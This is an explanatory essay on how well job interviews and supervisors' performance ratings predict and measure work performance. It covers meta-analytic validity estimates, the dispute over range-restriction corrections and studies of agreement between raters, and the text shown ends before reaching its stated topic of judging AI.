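# How well job interviews and performance reviews measure talent, why people overrate them, and what this implies for judging AI

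## What it means for an interview or a review to measure talent

Employers rely most on job interviews and performance reviews to judge how good people are at their work. An employer interviews applicants to predict how well they would do a job, and reviews employees, usually once or twice a year, to grade how well they have done it. Industrial psychologists have studied both methods for over a century. *A brief history of the selection interview*, a review of a hundred years of this research, rates the interview as modest in reliability and validity but predicts that employers will keep using it. Parker (1981), in a thesis on recruitment at Dunlop's tyre factory in Speke, Liverpool, described interviewing as almost universal in British industry and commerce at the time.

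*Improving the selection interview* traces evidence of disagreement between interviewers to 1915, when a psychologist named Scott found no agreement over the relative merits of applicants for sales jobs. In *Judging Human Character* (1922), the American psychologist Harry Hollingworth reported that sales managers who interviewed the same applicants ranked them very differently. Fick (1978), in *Enkele aspekte in verband met Onderhoudvoering* ("Some aspects of interviewing"), still cited Hollingworth's book as an early demonstration that experienced interviewers give unreliable judgements. By 1926 Bingham and Freyd, in their handbook *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, treated disagreement as normal. They advised anyone who wanted to introduce tests to compare the judgements of independent interviewers first, because the wide disagreement would usually make the case for tests.

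The managers disagreed so much that some of them must have been wrong, unless they had different jobs in mind. To find out which ones were wrong, and whether any were right, someone has to hire the applicants and later compare the rankings with their work.

### Interviews, ratings and what they sample

An unstructured interview is a free conversation without fixed questions or scoring rules. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Real interviews fall anywhere between the two. Wiesner (1992), in *The Contributions of Job Relevance, Timing, and Rating Scale to the Validity*, ran a controlled experiment on three elements of structure: whether the questions bear on the job, when the interviewer makes the ratings, and what scale the interviewer uses. Even a little structure may matter. Fick describes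 a 1969 experiment that found a considerable improvement when interviewers just worked from an application form.

In an unstructured interview, two interviewers can have quite different conversations with the same person. They may ask about different things or weigh the same fact differently, and the candidate may be in a different mood or warm to one of them more. First impressions then affect the rest of the interview. On average, interviewers reach a final decision four minutes into a thirty-minute interview, according to research reviewed by Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000), and those who like an applicant early on spend more of the remaining time selling the applicant on the company.

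A performance rating is a score that a supervisor, colleague or subordinate gives an employee's work. Like an interview rating, it is one person's judgement of another and has some of the same weaknesses, even though it looks like a record of fact.

Interviews and performance reviews measure talent only indirectly. *Psychological Tests in Business* (Kornhauser and Kingsbury, 1924) compares a psychological test to the work of a grain buyer, who examines a sample and trusts that the rest of the carload is like it. An interview is also a sample, but it is half an hour of talk with a stranger, and the work it is meant to represent may be several years of selling, nursing or repairing machines. We need evidence to know how closely the two resemble each other.

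### Six invented candidates

Suppose two interviewers separately give each of the same six applicants a score out of ten. The employer hires all six, and after a year a supervisor rates their work without ever having seen the interview scores.

| Candidate | First interviewer | Second interviewer | Supervisor's rating after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Carla | 7 | 8 | 9 |
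| Dan | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Eve | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Femi | 4 | 6 | 5 |

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two columns like these move together. It is 1 when the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Between the first interviewer's scores and the supervisor's ratings, r is .43. High scores tend to go with high ratings, but the supervisor rated Ada, the interviewer's favourite, fourth of six.

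That .43 is the first interviewer's predictive validity, which is how strongly a score given now correlates with performance measured later. The second interviewer's is .31. The supervisor's rating is the criterion, the later measure used to check the prediction. With only six people, these figures mean very little, because changing one rating would move them a good deal.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements of the same person agree. When two raters score the same people, the correlation between their scores is called interrater reliability. For the two interviewers here it is .60. Parker puts the usual standard in psychological measurement for decisions about individuals at about .80, so .60 is too low. In the studies Parker reviewed, agreement between interviewers on a candidate's overall suitability ranged from .20 to .85. When the same interviewer judged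 the same candidate twice, the correlation was usually .80 or .90, although memory may explain part of that. This consistency may be one reason why interviewers feel so sure of their private impressions.

High reliability does not guarantee validity. Two interviewers who both favour tall applicants will agree closely, but their scores won't predict job performance if height has no bearing on the job.

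### The trouble with the criterion

All of this arithmetic depends on the last column of the table. If the supervisor misjudged Dan, the interviewer who gave Dan a low score gets blamed for the supervisor's mistake.

In some jobs, output can be counted, which avoids relying on the supervisor's opinion. Bingham and Freyd described a study of several hundred machine operators in a clothing plant, where the criterion was the percentage of a timed production standard that each worker reached. Sales can also be counted, but Bingham and Freyd pointed out that they are harder to compare fairly because they depend on the territory, the competition and how thoroughly others have already worked the market. They added that some executives had theories about who could sell (tall men, blonds, college men) and gave special incentives to salesmen of that type. Those incentives would affect the sales figures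 and make the theory look partly correct.

For most jobs there is no good count, so researchers use ratings instead. The same handbook lists several errors in these ratings. Judges rate their friends higher than they rate other people, and supervisors tend to rate long-serving employees above new ones, partly because they will not admit that someone has failed to improve under their direction. Another error is the halo effect, in which a general attitude to someone affects the score for each separate ability. Psychologists use the term "rater effect" for the part of a rating that reflects the rater rather than the person rated.

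When the criterion is recorded also matters. Another early handbook, *Employment Psychology*, describes a former soda-fountain clerk whom a foreman ranked fourth among a group of trainees and kept on after the course as a handy man around the machines. The foreman grew disappointed with him and finally ranked him ninth. A researcher who had used the first ranking as the criterion would have been checking one early impression against another.

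Parker lists several flaws in studies that make the interview look better than it is. The supervisor may know what the interviewer predicted and rate accordingly, or the same people may make both judgements. The interviewer may already know how the person performs. Often the interviewer has also read an application form or test scores, so nobody can tell how much the conversation itself contributed to the forecast.

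### Why observed correlations are often too low

Two other problems usually lower the figure. The first is range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when researchers can study only the people an employer selected. Employers seldom hire everyone they interview. If this one had hired only the first interviewer's top three, the records would cover only Ada, Ben and Carla, whose later ratings are in the reverse order of their interview scores. The interview would seem to rank people backwards, even though it correctly put Eve and Femi at the bottom. A complete reversal is an accident of such a tiny example, but in general, among people who all scored well, small differences in score are a poor guide to who will do better.

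When existing staff were too few or too alike, Bingham and Freyd wanted employers to hire applicants as an experiment, regardless of their test scores. Few employers will do this, so researchers generally estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants. The estimate depends on assumptions about how varied the applicants were.

The other problem is attenuation, the lowering of a correlation by random error in the measures. An interviewer's score may depend partly on the hour of the day, and a supervisor's rating on which week comes to mind. These errors can make the observed correlation weak even when the underlying relation is strong. Researchers correct for this too, using estimates of reliability. But an employer has to decide using the noisy interview score, and a correction for errors in the interview gives the validity of a more reliable interview than the one that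 took place. Correcting for errors in the performance measure is easier to defend, since the employer cares about the work and not about errors in the supervisor's rating. Much of the dispute over published validity figures concerns the size of these corrections.

### From a correlation to a pair of candidates

A correlation of .42 is easier to picture as a choice between two candidates. In nine of the table's fifteen possible pairs, or 60%, the candidate with the higher score from the first interviewer also got the higher rating a year later, compared with the 50% that coin flips would get on average.

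For large groups there is a formula. If both measures follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance that the higher-scored of two randomly chosen candidates is the better performer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The reasoning is geometric. Take the gap between two candidates' later performances. One part of it follows the gap in their interview scores, in proportion to r, and the rest is unrelated to the scores. Plot the score gap along one axis and the unrelated part along the other, both in standard units. The cloud of all possible pairs is then round, so every direction from its centre is equally likely. When r is 0, the directions in which the interviewer has the order right fill exactly half the circle. As r rises they fill a further angle of 2 × arcsin(r) out of the full 2π, and that is the second term of the formula.

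The middle values below fall within the published range for interviews. The second column gives r squared, the share of variation in performance that a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for.

| r | r squared | Chance that the higher-scored candidate is the better performer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| .19 | 4% | 56% |
| .42 | 18% | 64% |
| .50 | 25% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

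At a correlation of .19, an interviewer choosing between two people picks the worse one 44 times in 100, and at .50 still 33 times. These are averages over all pairs. When two finalists have almost the same score, as they often do, the chance of picking the worse one is closer to 50%. It is lower than the table suggests when the scores are far apart.

The money an employer gains from selection rises in proportion to r, not its square, so it is a mistake to conclude from the squared figure that an interview with a validity of .19 is 96% worthless. The gain also depends on how choosy the employer can be and how much performance varies. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) points out that in the limiting case, where everyone would perform equally well once hired, no selection method could be worth anything.

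Suppose the value of a year's work has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $10,000 across employees, and the employer hires the better-scored half of its applicants. That half scores on average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain per person over hiring at random is then 0.8 × $10,000 × r, where r is the validity. This is about $1,500 a year at a validity of .19 and $3,400 at .42. Over a hundred hires, the gain is roughly $150,000 or $340,000 a year, before the cost of interviewing.

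So a method can be well worth paying for and still be a poor guide to any one person. Kornhauser and Kingsbury saw this in the case of tests, which they thought employers should judge against the available alternatives rather than perfection. They asked whether tests led to "appreciably better judgments" than an employer could reach without them. The same standard should apply to interviews, where the alternative may be a test, a work sample or a careful reading of the application.

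### Three separate claims

Overconfidence is having more confidence in one's judgements than their accuracy justifies. If an interviewer is 90% sure of having picked the better of two candidates, but the method used picks the better one 64% of the time, the interviewer is overconfident by 26 percentage points.

Critics of interviews often treat three separate claims as one: that interviews are a weak method, that people believe they are a strong one, and that interviewers are too confident in their individual judgements. Any of these could be true without the others. An employer might know that interviews predict little and still hold them as a courtesy, or to tell candidates about the job. Parker noticed interviewers who seemed to doubt their colleagues' skill but never their own, which a general question about the value of interviews would not reveal.

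Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence, and the following sections test them separately. Correlations with later performance show whether the method is weak, and surveys show what people believe about it. Highhouse (2008) plotted how effective people thought various selection methods were, on a scale from 1 to 5, against the correlations researchers had found. Ratings and correlations have no common unit, so this kind of comparison can show that people rank the methods in the wrong order, but not how much they overrate any one of them.

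Overconfidence in single judgements is the hardest of the three to establish. In a 1968 study that Parker cites, Downs asked interviewers after the interview how confident they were of their decision. Of these interviewers, 81% said they were 75% confident, and another 3% said 100%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 56% or 64% in the table because they measure different things. If four in five applicants would have done the job acceptably, an interviewer who is 75% sure that a new employee will do so is, if anything, underconfident. To show overconfidence, researchers have to ask people for a definite prediction and how certain they are of it, and then find out how often they were right.

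## Pooled studies of how well interviews predict job performance

Most studies are too small to show on their own whether interviews are a weak method. In the best-known collection, the average study of job performance covered about 160 people. If the true correlation between interview ratings and job performance were .20 in every workplace, studies of that size would still report correlations from about .05 to .35, depending on who took part. Psychologists therefore combine studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary that treats each study's correlation as one observation.

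### How a meta-analysis of validity works

The analyst first averages the correlations, giving more weight to larger studies. For a study of 50 people with a correlation of .30 and one of 200 people with .10, the weighted average is .14, while the unweighted average is .20.

The next step is to work out how much of the disagreement between studies is luck. Sampling alone should give the correlations a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of roughly

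(1 − r²)² / (N − 1)

where r is the average correlation and N the number of people per study. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 160 correlations between interview scores and job performance, from 25,244 people. The average was .20 and the standard deviation .15, which is a variance of .0225. The formula predicts about .006. Luck therefore explains only about a quarter of the differences, and most of the rest remained after the team allowed for differences in how reliably each study measured things. Interviews seem to predict better in some places than in others.

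The result also depends on what the analyst counts as an interview and how job performance is measured. McDaniel and colleagues excluded a study in which interviewers screened three people a minute. When a study had both supervisors' ratings and production records, they used the ratings. Their averages therefore mostly show how closely interviewers agree with supervisors, and much less about how well interviews predict output.

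### The two corrections, with numbers

An average like .20 underestimates how well interviews predict performance if the supervisors' ratings contain random error or if the studies covered only people who got the job. The correction for rating error, called the correction for attenuation, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. An observed correlation of .30 becomes .42 if the reliability is .52, and .37 if it is .65. These two reliabilities are rival estimates of how much supervisors agree, which the next section examines. From the same data, assuming a lower reliability produces a higher estimate of how well interviews predict performance.

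The correction for range restriction takes a little more work. Suppose the correlation among the people an employer hired is .25. Squared, this means that 6.25% of the variation in their performance follows the interview score and 93.75% does not. Suppose also that their scores spread only 70% as widely as those of all applicants. In the full group, the part that follows the score would be larger by a factor of 1/0.7², or about two, and the unrelated part would stay the same size. That gives 12.8 parts against 93.75, or 12% of the new total, and the square root of 12% is about .35. If the hired group's spread is 90% of the applicants', the same steps give only .28. In general,

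corrected r = r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²))

where u is the hired group's spread divided by the applicants' spread. This version assumes that the employer hired on the interview score alone.

Analysts usually apply both corrections. The table starts from an observed correlation of .25 and corrects for the ratings first.

| Hired group's spread | Reliability of ratings .52 | Reliability of ratings .65 |
|---|---|---|
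| 70% of applicants' | .47 | .42 |
| 90% of applicants' | .38 | .34 |
| Not corrected | .35 | .31 |

Two experts can thus start with the same observed correlation of .25 and arrive at .47 and .31 without either making an arithmetic mistake. An employer choosing between two candidates would pick the better one 66% of the time if the first figure is right and 60% if the second is. The experts all accept the formulas but disagree about which values of u and reliability to put into them, because the original studies seldom report either.

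### Estimates up to 1998

The first reviews to average the correlations between interview ratings and job performance found low values. McDaniel and colleagues list three, from 1971, 1982 and 1984, with averages of .16, .19 and .14 for supervisors' ratings or similar measures. None used more than 30 correlations or separated structured from unstructured interviews. Many personnel psychologists concluded that interviews had low validity, and McDaniel and colleagues say they believed this too before doing their own study.

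In 1988, Wiesner and Cronshaw pooled 150 correlations and found that structured interviews predicted job performance much better than unstructured ones, with corrected averages of .63 and .20. A year later, Wright and two colleagues pooled 13 studies of structured interviews and got an average of .37, with a range of plausible values from −.07 to .77. When they dropped one study with a negative result, the average rose only to .39, but the range shrank to between .27 and .49. Because there were so few studies, excluding one odd result made the method look much more dependable.

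Structure is also a matter of degree. Huffcutt (1992) found that validity rose with standardisation at first and then fell. Scoring candidates on several specified criteria worked better than giving one overall score or scoring every answer separately. Validity was also higher when the same interviewer or panel saw all applicants. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Huffcutt and Arthur again concluded that structured interviews predict better.

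McDaniel and colleagues published the largest collection that same year. For structured interviews, the observed correlation of .24 rose to .31 after correction for error in the ratings, and to .44 after correction for range restriction. For unstructured interviews, the figures were .18, .23 and .33. The second correction relied on only 15 values of u, because few studies had reported how the spread of scores among employees compared with the spread among applicants. The team dropped one value as an outlier, and the other 14 ranged from .45 to .96 and averaged .68. Because these might not be typical, the team reported every result with and without the range-restriction correction.

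Other comparisons in the same data were counterintuitive. Interviews with one interviewer predicted job performance better than panels did (.43 against .32). Interviewers who could see a candidate's mental test scores predicted it less well than those who could not (.26 against .45), although for most of the correlations it was unknown whether the interviewers could see the scores.

Schmidt and Hunter then gave the figures that became standard: .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. By 2023 other authors had cited their summary more than 6,500 times. Both figures match the 1994 paper's results for one subset of its data, job-related interviews checked against ratings made only for research. McDaniel and colleagues thought such ratings were more accurate than the ones in company files, which tend to be more lenient. But the .38 came from only nine correlations and 531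 people. When the studies used ordinary company appraisals instead, unstructured interviews had the higher figure, .41 compared with .37 for structured ones.

### How the two kinds of interview came out level

Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, reanalyzed the 1994 data with different statistical methods. They pointed out that employers rarely hire on an interview score alone. Employers also consider application forms, references and sometimes tests, so the narrowing of the range of interview scores among the people they hire is mostly indirect.

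This affects the correction because interview scores are partly noise. Hiring on the scores narrows the spread of both the noise and the real differences between candidates, while hiring on other grounds narrows only the real differences. In that second case, if the scores have narrowed to 68% of their original spread, the real differences must have narrowed further. Oh and colleagues calculated that they narrowed to 60% for structured interviews and 49% for unstructured ones, which contain more noise.

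Their starting figure for unstructured interviews was .19. Correcting for error in the supervisors' ratings raises it to .24, and correcting for error in the interview raises it to about .40. Correcting for the narrowing then gives .66. The last step puts the interview's errors back, because an employer has to use the interview with those errors, and this gives .56. Structured interviews started at .27 and also ended at .56.

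Oh and colleagues also adjusted for publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results go unpublished. The results of small studies should fall evenly on both sides of the average. If the weak ones are missing, the spread is lopsided, and a method called trim and fill estimates how many studies would restore the balance. It added 19 correlations to the 106 for structured interviews and none to those for unstructured interviews. This lowered the structured figure to .45, below the unstructured one. A 2016 working paper by Schmidt, Oh and Shaffer also found that the two types predicted performance about equally well.

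Dropping structured questions because of this result would be rash. The calculation triples the observed figure for unstructured interviews by applying the same .68, from those 14 values, to every study of both types. If the true narrowing was slight, most of the increase disappears. The method also raises the figure most for the interviews on which interviewers agree least.

### The revision of 2022

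Sackett and three colleagues argued in a 2022 paper against using figures like .68. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the argument without most of the technical detail in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. It depends on the difference between predictive and concurrent studies. In a predictive study, researchers usually score applicants and look at their work later. In a concurrent study, they interview people who already have the job and compare the scores with current ratings. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses were concurrent. But the values of u came from predictive studies, because researchers knew the spread of applicants' scores only in those studies.

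In a concurrent study, the employer hired people before the researchers' interview took place. Hiring can have narrowed the new scores only as far as they correlate with whatever the employer used at the time. The size of this effect follows from

u² = 1 − c²(1 − v²)

where c is the correlation between the new interview and the original basis for hiring, and v is the narrowing on that original basis. Take an employer that hired only the best tenth of applicants, which for normally distributed scores makes v about .41. With c at .50, which Sackett and colleagues regard as roughly the upper end for two different selection methods, u is .89. To get down to .68, c would have to be about .80.

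Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier analysts had applied a large correction for range restriction to many studies that needed almost none. Their own rule was to correct only when they had a sound basis for estimating the restriction. Of the eleven selection methods they could compare with Schmidt and Hunter's list, nine had lower estimated correlations with job performance, by .08 to .21. Structured interviews fell by only .09, to .42, which moved them to first place. Tests of general mental ability fell from .51 to .31, and unstructured interviews from .38 to .19.

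| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Wiesner and Cronshaw | .63 | .20 |
| McDaniel and colleagues, ratings corrected only | .31 | .23 |
| McDaniel and colleagues, both corrections | .44 | .33 |
| Schmidt and Hunter | .51 | .38 |
| Oh and colleagues, indirect narrowing | .56 | .56 |
| Oh and colleagues, also adjusted for missing studies | .45 | .56 |
| Sackett and colleagues | .42 | .19 |

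The new .42 is well above the .31 that McDaniel and colleagues got without the range correction, so it can't be just the 1994 figure with that correction removed. Sackett and colleagues say newer data also changed some of their estimates.

One of the journal's reviewers asked, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago?" Practitioners told the team they were relieved, because they had never been able to match the old figures in studies of their own companies. This evidence is informal, but the practitioners had a commercial reason to prefer high numbers.

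### Objections and replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice against correcting concurrent studies. They described conditions in which hiring considerably narrows the range of existing employees' scores. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett's team accepted that such conditions exist but argued that they are uncommon and unlikely to apply to most of the studies. Neither side can count the studies that meet these conditions, because most of the original studies don't describe how the employer had hired people.

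Ones and Viswesvaran went further and rejected the idea that predictive and concurrent studies differ. They argued that mental tests show similar observed correlations in both, which suggests similar narrowing. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, answered that this comparison mixes predictive studies in which the employer used the test to choose people with others in which it gave the test but ignored the scores. Only the first kind should show heavy narrowing.

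Oh, Mendoza and Le, another group of critics, had quoted a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and others as saying that concurrent and predictive studies give roughly equal results. The reply quotes the rest of the sentence, which adds that both give higher correlations than studies in which the employer used the test to hire. For mental tests, the average correlation was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies that ignored the scores and .26 in those where the scores affected hiring, which is the order Sackett's argument implies. By the formula for correcting range restriction, narrowing the spread of scores to about 75% of its original width would be enough to lower the correlation from .34 to .26. However, the three groups contained different studies, so narrowing may not be the only reason for the gap.

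Ones and Viswesvaran also defended an older estimate of narrowing, a u of .67, from a large set of studies of the US Employment Service's aptitude tests. Nobody had the spread of applicants' scores for these studies either. Hunter, who analyzed them, had pooled employees from many jobs and used them as a stand-in for applicants. Sackett and colleagues report that a later reanalysis of the same records gave .77, which rises to .86 after adjusting for applicants to any one job being more alike than workers in general. In a newer set of about 38,000 people, the same approach gave almost no narrowing.

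Oh, Mendoza and Le also objected to what they saw as all-or-nothing thinking, in which an analyst makes no correction for narrowing without good information about it. Sackett and colleagues replied that leaving out the correction usually produces only a small underestimate, and that they prefer to err on the low side. But a deliberately low estimate is still biased, and an employer deciding whether to pay for better interviews needs the most accurate figure available.

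Other commentators raised broader doubts:

- Schoen questioned correcting for range restriction at all, since restriction is part of the real world. Sackett and colleagues answered that employers choose among applicants and need to know how well a method works for them.
- Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, thought the revision rested on too many subjective decisions to justify a smaller role for mental tests.
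- Cucina and Hayes pointed out how little anyone knows about what supervisors' ratings measure. Sackett and colleagues conceded this, adding that most knowledge about selection methods depends on such ratings.

The case against applying one large correction to every study is strong. It follows from a formula that both sides use, and the critics offered no direct measurement of heavy narrowing in concurrent studies of interviews. The exact new figures are less certain, because most of the evidence in the exchange comes from mental tests. Structured interviews lead in nearly all the estimates. The exceptions come from using company appraisals as the criterion or applying the large correction for indirect narrowing.

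### How much validity varies between settings

An employer who introduces structured interviews may get a result well above or below the average of .42. Meta-analysts usually report this variation as an 80% credibility interval, which DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) define as the bounds expected to contain 80% of the true values in different settings. Sackett and colleagues put the interval for structured interviews at .18 to .66, after allowing for sampling error. One setting in ten should fall below .18, where structured interviews do no better than an average unstructured interview.

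For unstructured interviews, the interval runs from −.01 to about .40, with the upper end calculated from the reported spread. McDaniel and colleagues tested whether a method's validity carries over to new settings by checking that the 10th percentile of the distribution was above zero. Unstructured interviews passed this test in 1994, with a value of .17, but narrowly fail it on the 2022 figures.

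A cautious employer might therefore care more about the low end of the interval than the average. Sackett and colleagues compare structured interviews with biodata, which are questions about a person's past, with answers scored by how well they have predicted performance. Biodata average .38, slightly less than structured interviews, but the low end of their interval is higher, at .26.

Some of the spread arises because "structured" covers very different interviews. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, count as many as 18 elements of structure. A typical interview uses six of them, and the six can differ between studies. Question wording also matters, because a candidate asked to describe dealing with an angry client may recall their typical performance or their best, and the two are only weakly related. Within seconds, the candidate also has to understand the question,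 search their memory for suitable episodes, compare them, recall the details of one and turn it into a story. People who tell stories well have an advantage, which is fair when the job is in sales but adds error when it is in tax accounting. Huffcutt and Murphy offer these as likely causes, and researchers have yet to work out how much each contributes.

### Agreement between interviewers as a limit

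A score can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so agreement between interviewers limits how well their ratings can predict job performance. The usual figures for agreement make interviews look more reliable than they are. In the studies that McDaniel and colleagues collected, agreement was .84 for structured interviews and .68 for unstructured job-related ones, but the interviewers had nearly always sat in the same room and heard the same answers.

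When two interviewers saw a candidate on separate occasions, their agreement about that candidate averaged .52 across 41 results. (This matches the reliability of supervisors' ratings used earlier only by coincidence.) To explain why agreement was not higher, McDaniel and colleagues attributed 19% of the variation in scores to interviewers disagreeing over the same conversation and another 29% to the candidate's answers differing from one occasion to the next. A panel reduces only the first kind of error, because all its members hear the same answers.

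An interview with a reliability of .52 can correlate at most .72 with performance. That is far above any validity in the table, so disagreement alone can't explain why interviews predict so modestly, though it does lower the correlation. An interview that would correlate .50 with performance without random error correlates .46 at a reliability of .84 and .36 at .52.

Employers can recover some of this by averaging several separate interviews. Oh and colleagues cite a calculation by Schmidt and Zimmerman that three or four unstructured interviews together predict as well as one structured interview. That was plausible when the estimates were .33 for unstructured interviews and .44 for structured ones, but the gap is too wide with the 2022 estimates of .19 and .42. Averaging any number of unstructured interviews could close that gap only if a single one had a reliability of about .20 or less.

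How closely two interviews agree also matters to the range restriction dispute. Many employees in a concurrent study got their jobs partly through an earlier interview, and their scores on the new interview may correlate with their scores on the old one. If the correlation is .52, even hiring only the top tenth on the earlier interview would leave the standard deviation of the new scores at 88% of its value among all applicants. At .84, which Oh and colleagues estimate for structured interviews among applicants, it would fall to 64%. Sackett and colleagues allow for this exception when the old and new methods measure the same thing. How often it occurs with interviews depends on how employers hired the people in those studies, which the published reports mostly omit.

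### An interview is a method, not a trait

An interview is a way of collecting information, more like "paper and pencil" than like a particular test. A test of verbal ability measures verbal ability wherever an employer uses it, but one interview may measure knowledge of the job, another sociability and a third how well the candidate reasons aloud. McDaniel and colleagues wanted to analyse these qualities separately but found too few studies that reported a correlation for each. Wingate, Bourdage and Steel have since pooled the studies of specific qualities.

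Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, attribute part of the gap in validity between structured interviews (.42) and unstructured ones (.19) to what the interviews measure. If structured interviews do better partly because someone has thought about what the job requires, then reading out a fixed list of poorly chosen questions should not help much. Kevin Murphy (2023), in *Interpreting validity evidence*, argues that psychologists should stop ranking selection methods against each other. Employers usually combine several methods. Across the combinations of five common methods that Sackett and colleagues tried, average validity fell only from .51 on the older figures to .47 on the new ones.

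The interviews in these studies also differ from ordinary office interviews because researchers need scores to calculate a correlation. Even the "unstructured" interviewers had to rate candidates in some consistent way, while many interviewers in business write down no rating. McDaniel and colleagues thought that these short, casual conversations probably predict performance less well than the unstructured interviews in their data. They also noted an argument by Dreher, Ash and Hancock that studies may understate how well interviews predict, because most lump together interviewers who differ in skill and generosity, which can hide the accuracy of the good ones.

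## Studies of whether performance raters agree

Almost every validity figure for interviews depends on a supervisor's later rating of the employee, so it matters whether a second supervisor would have given the same rating. Psychologists check this by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same people.

### Agreement between supervisors

For more than 25 years, the usual figure for the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees was .52. It comes from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), in which Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt averaged the results of earlier studies. At .52, two supervisors who compare the same two employees will rank them in opposite orders about a third of the time. The analysis also found that raters always agreed more closely with themselves than with each other. So a supervisor's opinion is fairly stable,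 but much of it is specific to that supervisor.

Most of the people behind the .52 came from a 1990 study by Rothstein. They were supervisors themselves, and their direct manager and a second person in a good position to judge their work each rated them. Later research suggests that raters agree less when the people they rate are supervisors and when one of the raters is not the direct manager.

Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, objected to studies that compare a direct supervisor's ratings with a more senior leader's. Employers mostly rely on the direct supervisor's rating, so they kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee. The average correlation between the two raters rose to .65. It was .60 for ratings that companies used in their operations and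 .67 for ratings made only for research.

A larger analysis by Zhou, Shen and two colleagues, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), covered 132 samples and used a weighting method that stops a few very large studies from dominating. The overall average was again .65, but it was .57 for managers and .68 for other employees. Because of this gap, the team recommended correcting validity for rating errors with a figure for the type of job, or one from the organisation itself, instead of one average for every job. An observed interview validity of .25 becomes .33 with the figure for managers and .30 with the figure for other employees, compared with .35 under the old figure of .52.

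Even .65 is below the .80 that psychologists usually want for decisions about individuals. Averaging the ratings of two equally reliable supervisors would raise it to .79, by the standard formula 2r/(1 + r), but few employees have two direct supervisors.

Employees and their supervisors agree much less. In *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), Heidemeier and Moser found an average correlation of .22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, across 115 samples and 37,752 people. Correcting for errors in the ratings raised it only to .34. In Western samples, people also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. Surprise at a poor review is therefore common, and doesn't by itself show whether the employee or the supervisor is wrong.

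### Dividing a rating into its parts

To find out why raters disagree, psychologists divide the variance in ratings into parts that come from the employee, the rater, the dimension (the quality being judged, such as leadership or technical skill) and random error. The method assumes that what several raters' scores for an employee have in common comes from the employee, and that anything found in only one rater's scores comes from that rater or from chance.

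Suppose two supervisors rate the same four invented employees out of ten.

| Employee | First supervisor | Second supervisor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hugo | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Ines | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Jonas | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The first supervisor is more lenient and scores people two points higher on average. This is a rater effect, and it doesn't change the ranking if one supervisor rates everybody. But in most companies different supervisors rate different people. If the first supervisor rated only Ines and the second only Hugo, Ines would get a 7 and Hugo a 5, although both supervisors think Hugo is the better worker.

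We can remove the effect of leniency by writing each score as a distance from that supervisor's own average. The first supervisor's distances are +1, +2, 0 and −3, and the second's are +3, 0, −2 and −1. The variance of a supervisor's scores is the sum of the squared distances divided by three, which is one less than the number of employees. It happens to be 4.67 for both supervisors.

Multiplying the two distances for each employee, adding up the products and dividing by three again gives the covariance, which is 2. It measures what the two supervisors' ratings share, so it estimates the employee's part. The other 2.67 is a second kind of rater effect, mixed with random error. Even after allowing for leniency, the first supervisor thinks more highly of Hugo and Ines than the second does, and less highly of Gita and Jonas.

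The employee's share of the variance is 2 out of 4.67, or .43, which is also the correlation between the two supervisors' ratings. If different supervisors rate different employees, differences in their leniency add an estimated 1.33 to the variance, and the employee's share falls to a third. The same ratings can therefore have two reliabilities, depending on which employees the company wants to compare.

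If each supervisor gives Hugo only one score, nobody can tell whether the scores differ because of a personal opinion of him or a random error. Scores on several dimensions make it possible to tell. If one supervisor rates Hugo highly on everything and the other does not, the difference is probably an opinion, because random errors would not all go the same way.

The same reasoning applies to real data. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, analysed ratings of 22,420 managers. One rater's scores for a manager on two different dimensions correlated .81 on average, while two raters' scores for the same manager correlated only .21 on the same dimension and .15 on different dimensions.

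These three correlations give a rough division of the variance. Different raters' shared general impression of a manager accounts for .15. Judging the same dimension adds .06 (.21 minus .15). The part that runs through one rater's scores but not through other people's is .66 (.81 minus .15). That leaves .13 for error. Psychologists fit more careful statistical models to such data, but the individual rater still accounts for the largest share in those models.

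### Seven raters for each manager

Until the late 1990s, most studies of rater agreement had one boss, one colleague and one subordinate rate each person. When the boss and the subordinate disagreed, researchers couldn't tell whether bosses and subordinates generally rate people differently or whether just these two did.

Mount, Judge and colleagues (1998), in *Trait, Rater and Level Effects in 360-Degree Performance Ratings*, used a design that could separate the two explanations. Two bosses, two colleagues and two subordinates rated each of 2,350 managers, who also rated themselves. The best of the five statistical models the team compared treated each of the seven raters as a separate influence, alongside three dimensions of performance. It fitted the ratings much better than a model in which all raters at the same level shared one view.

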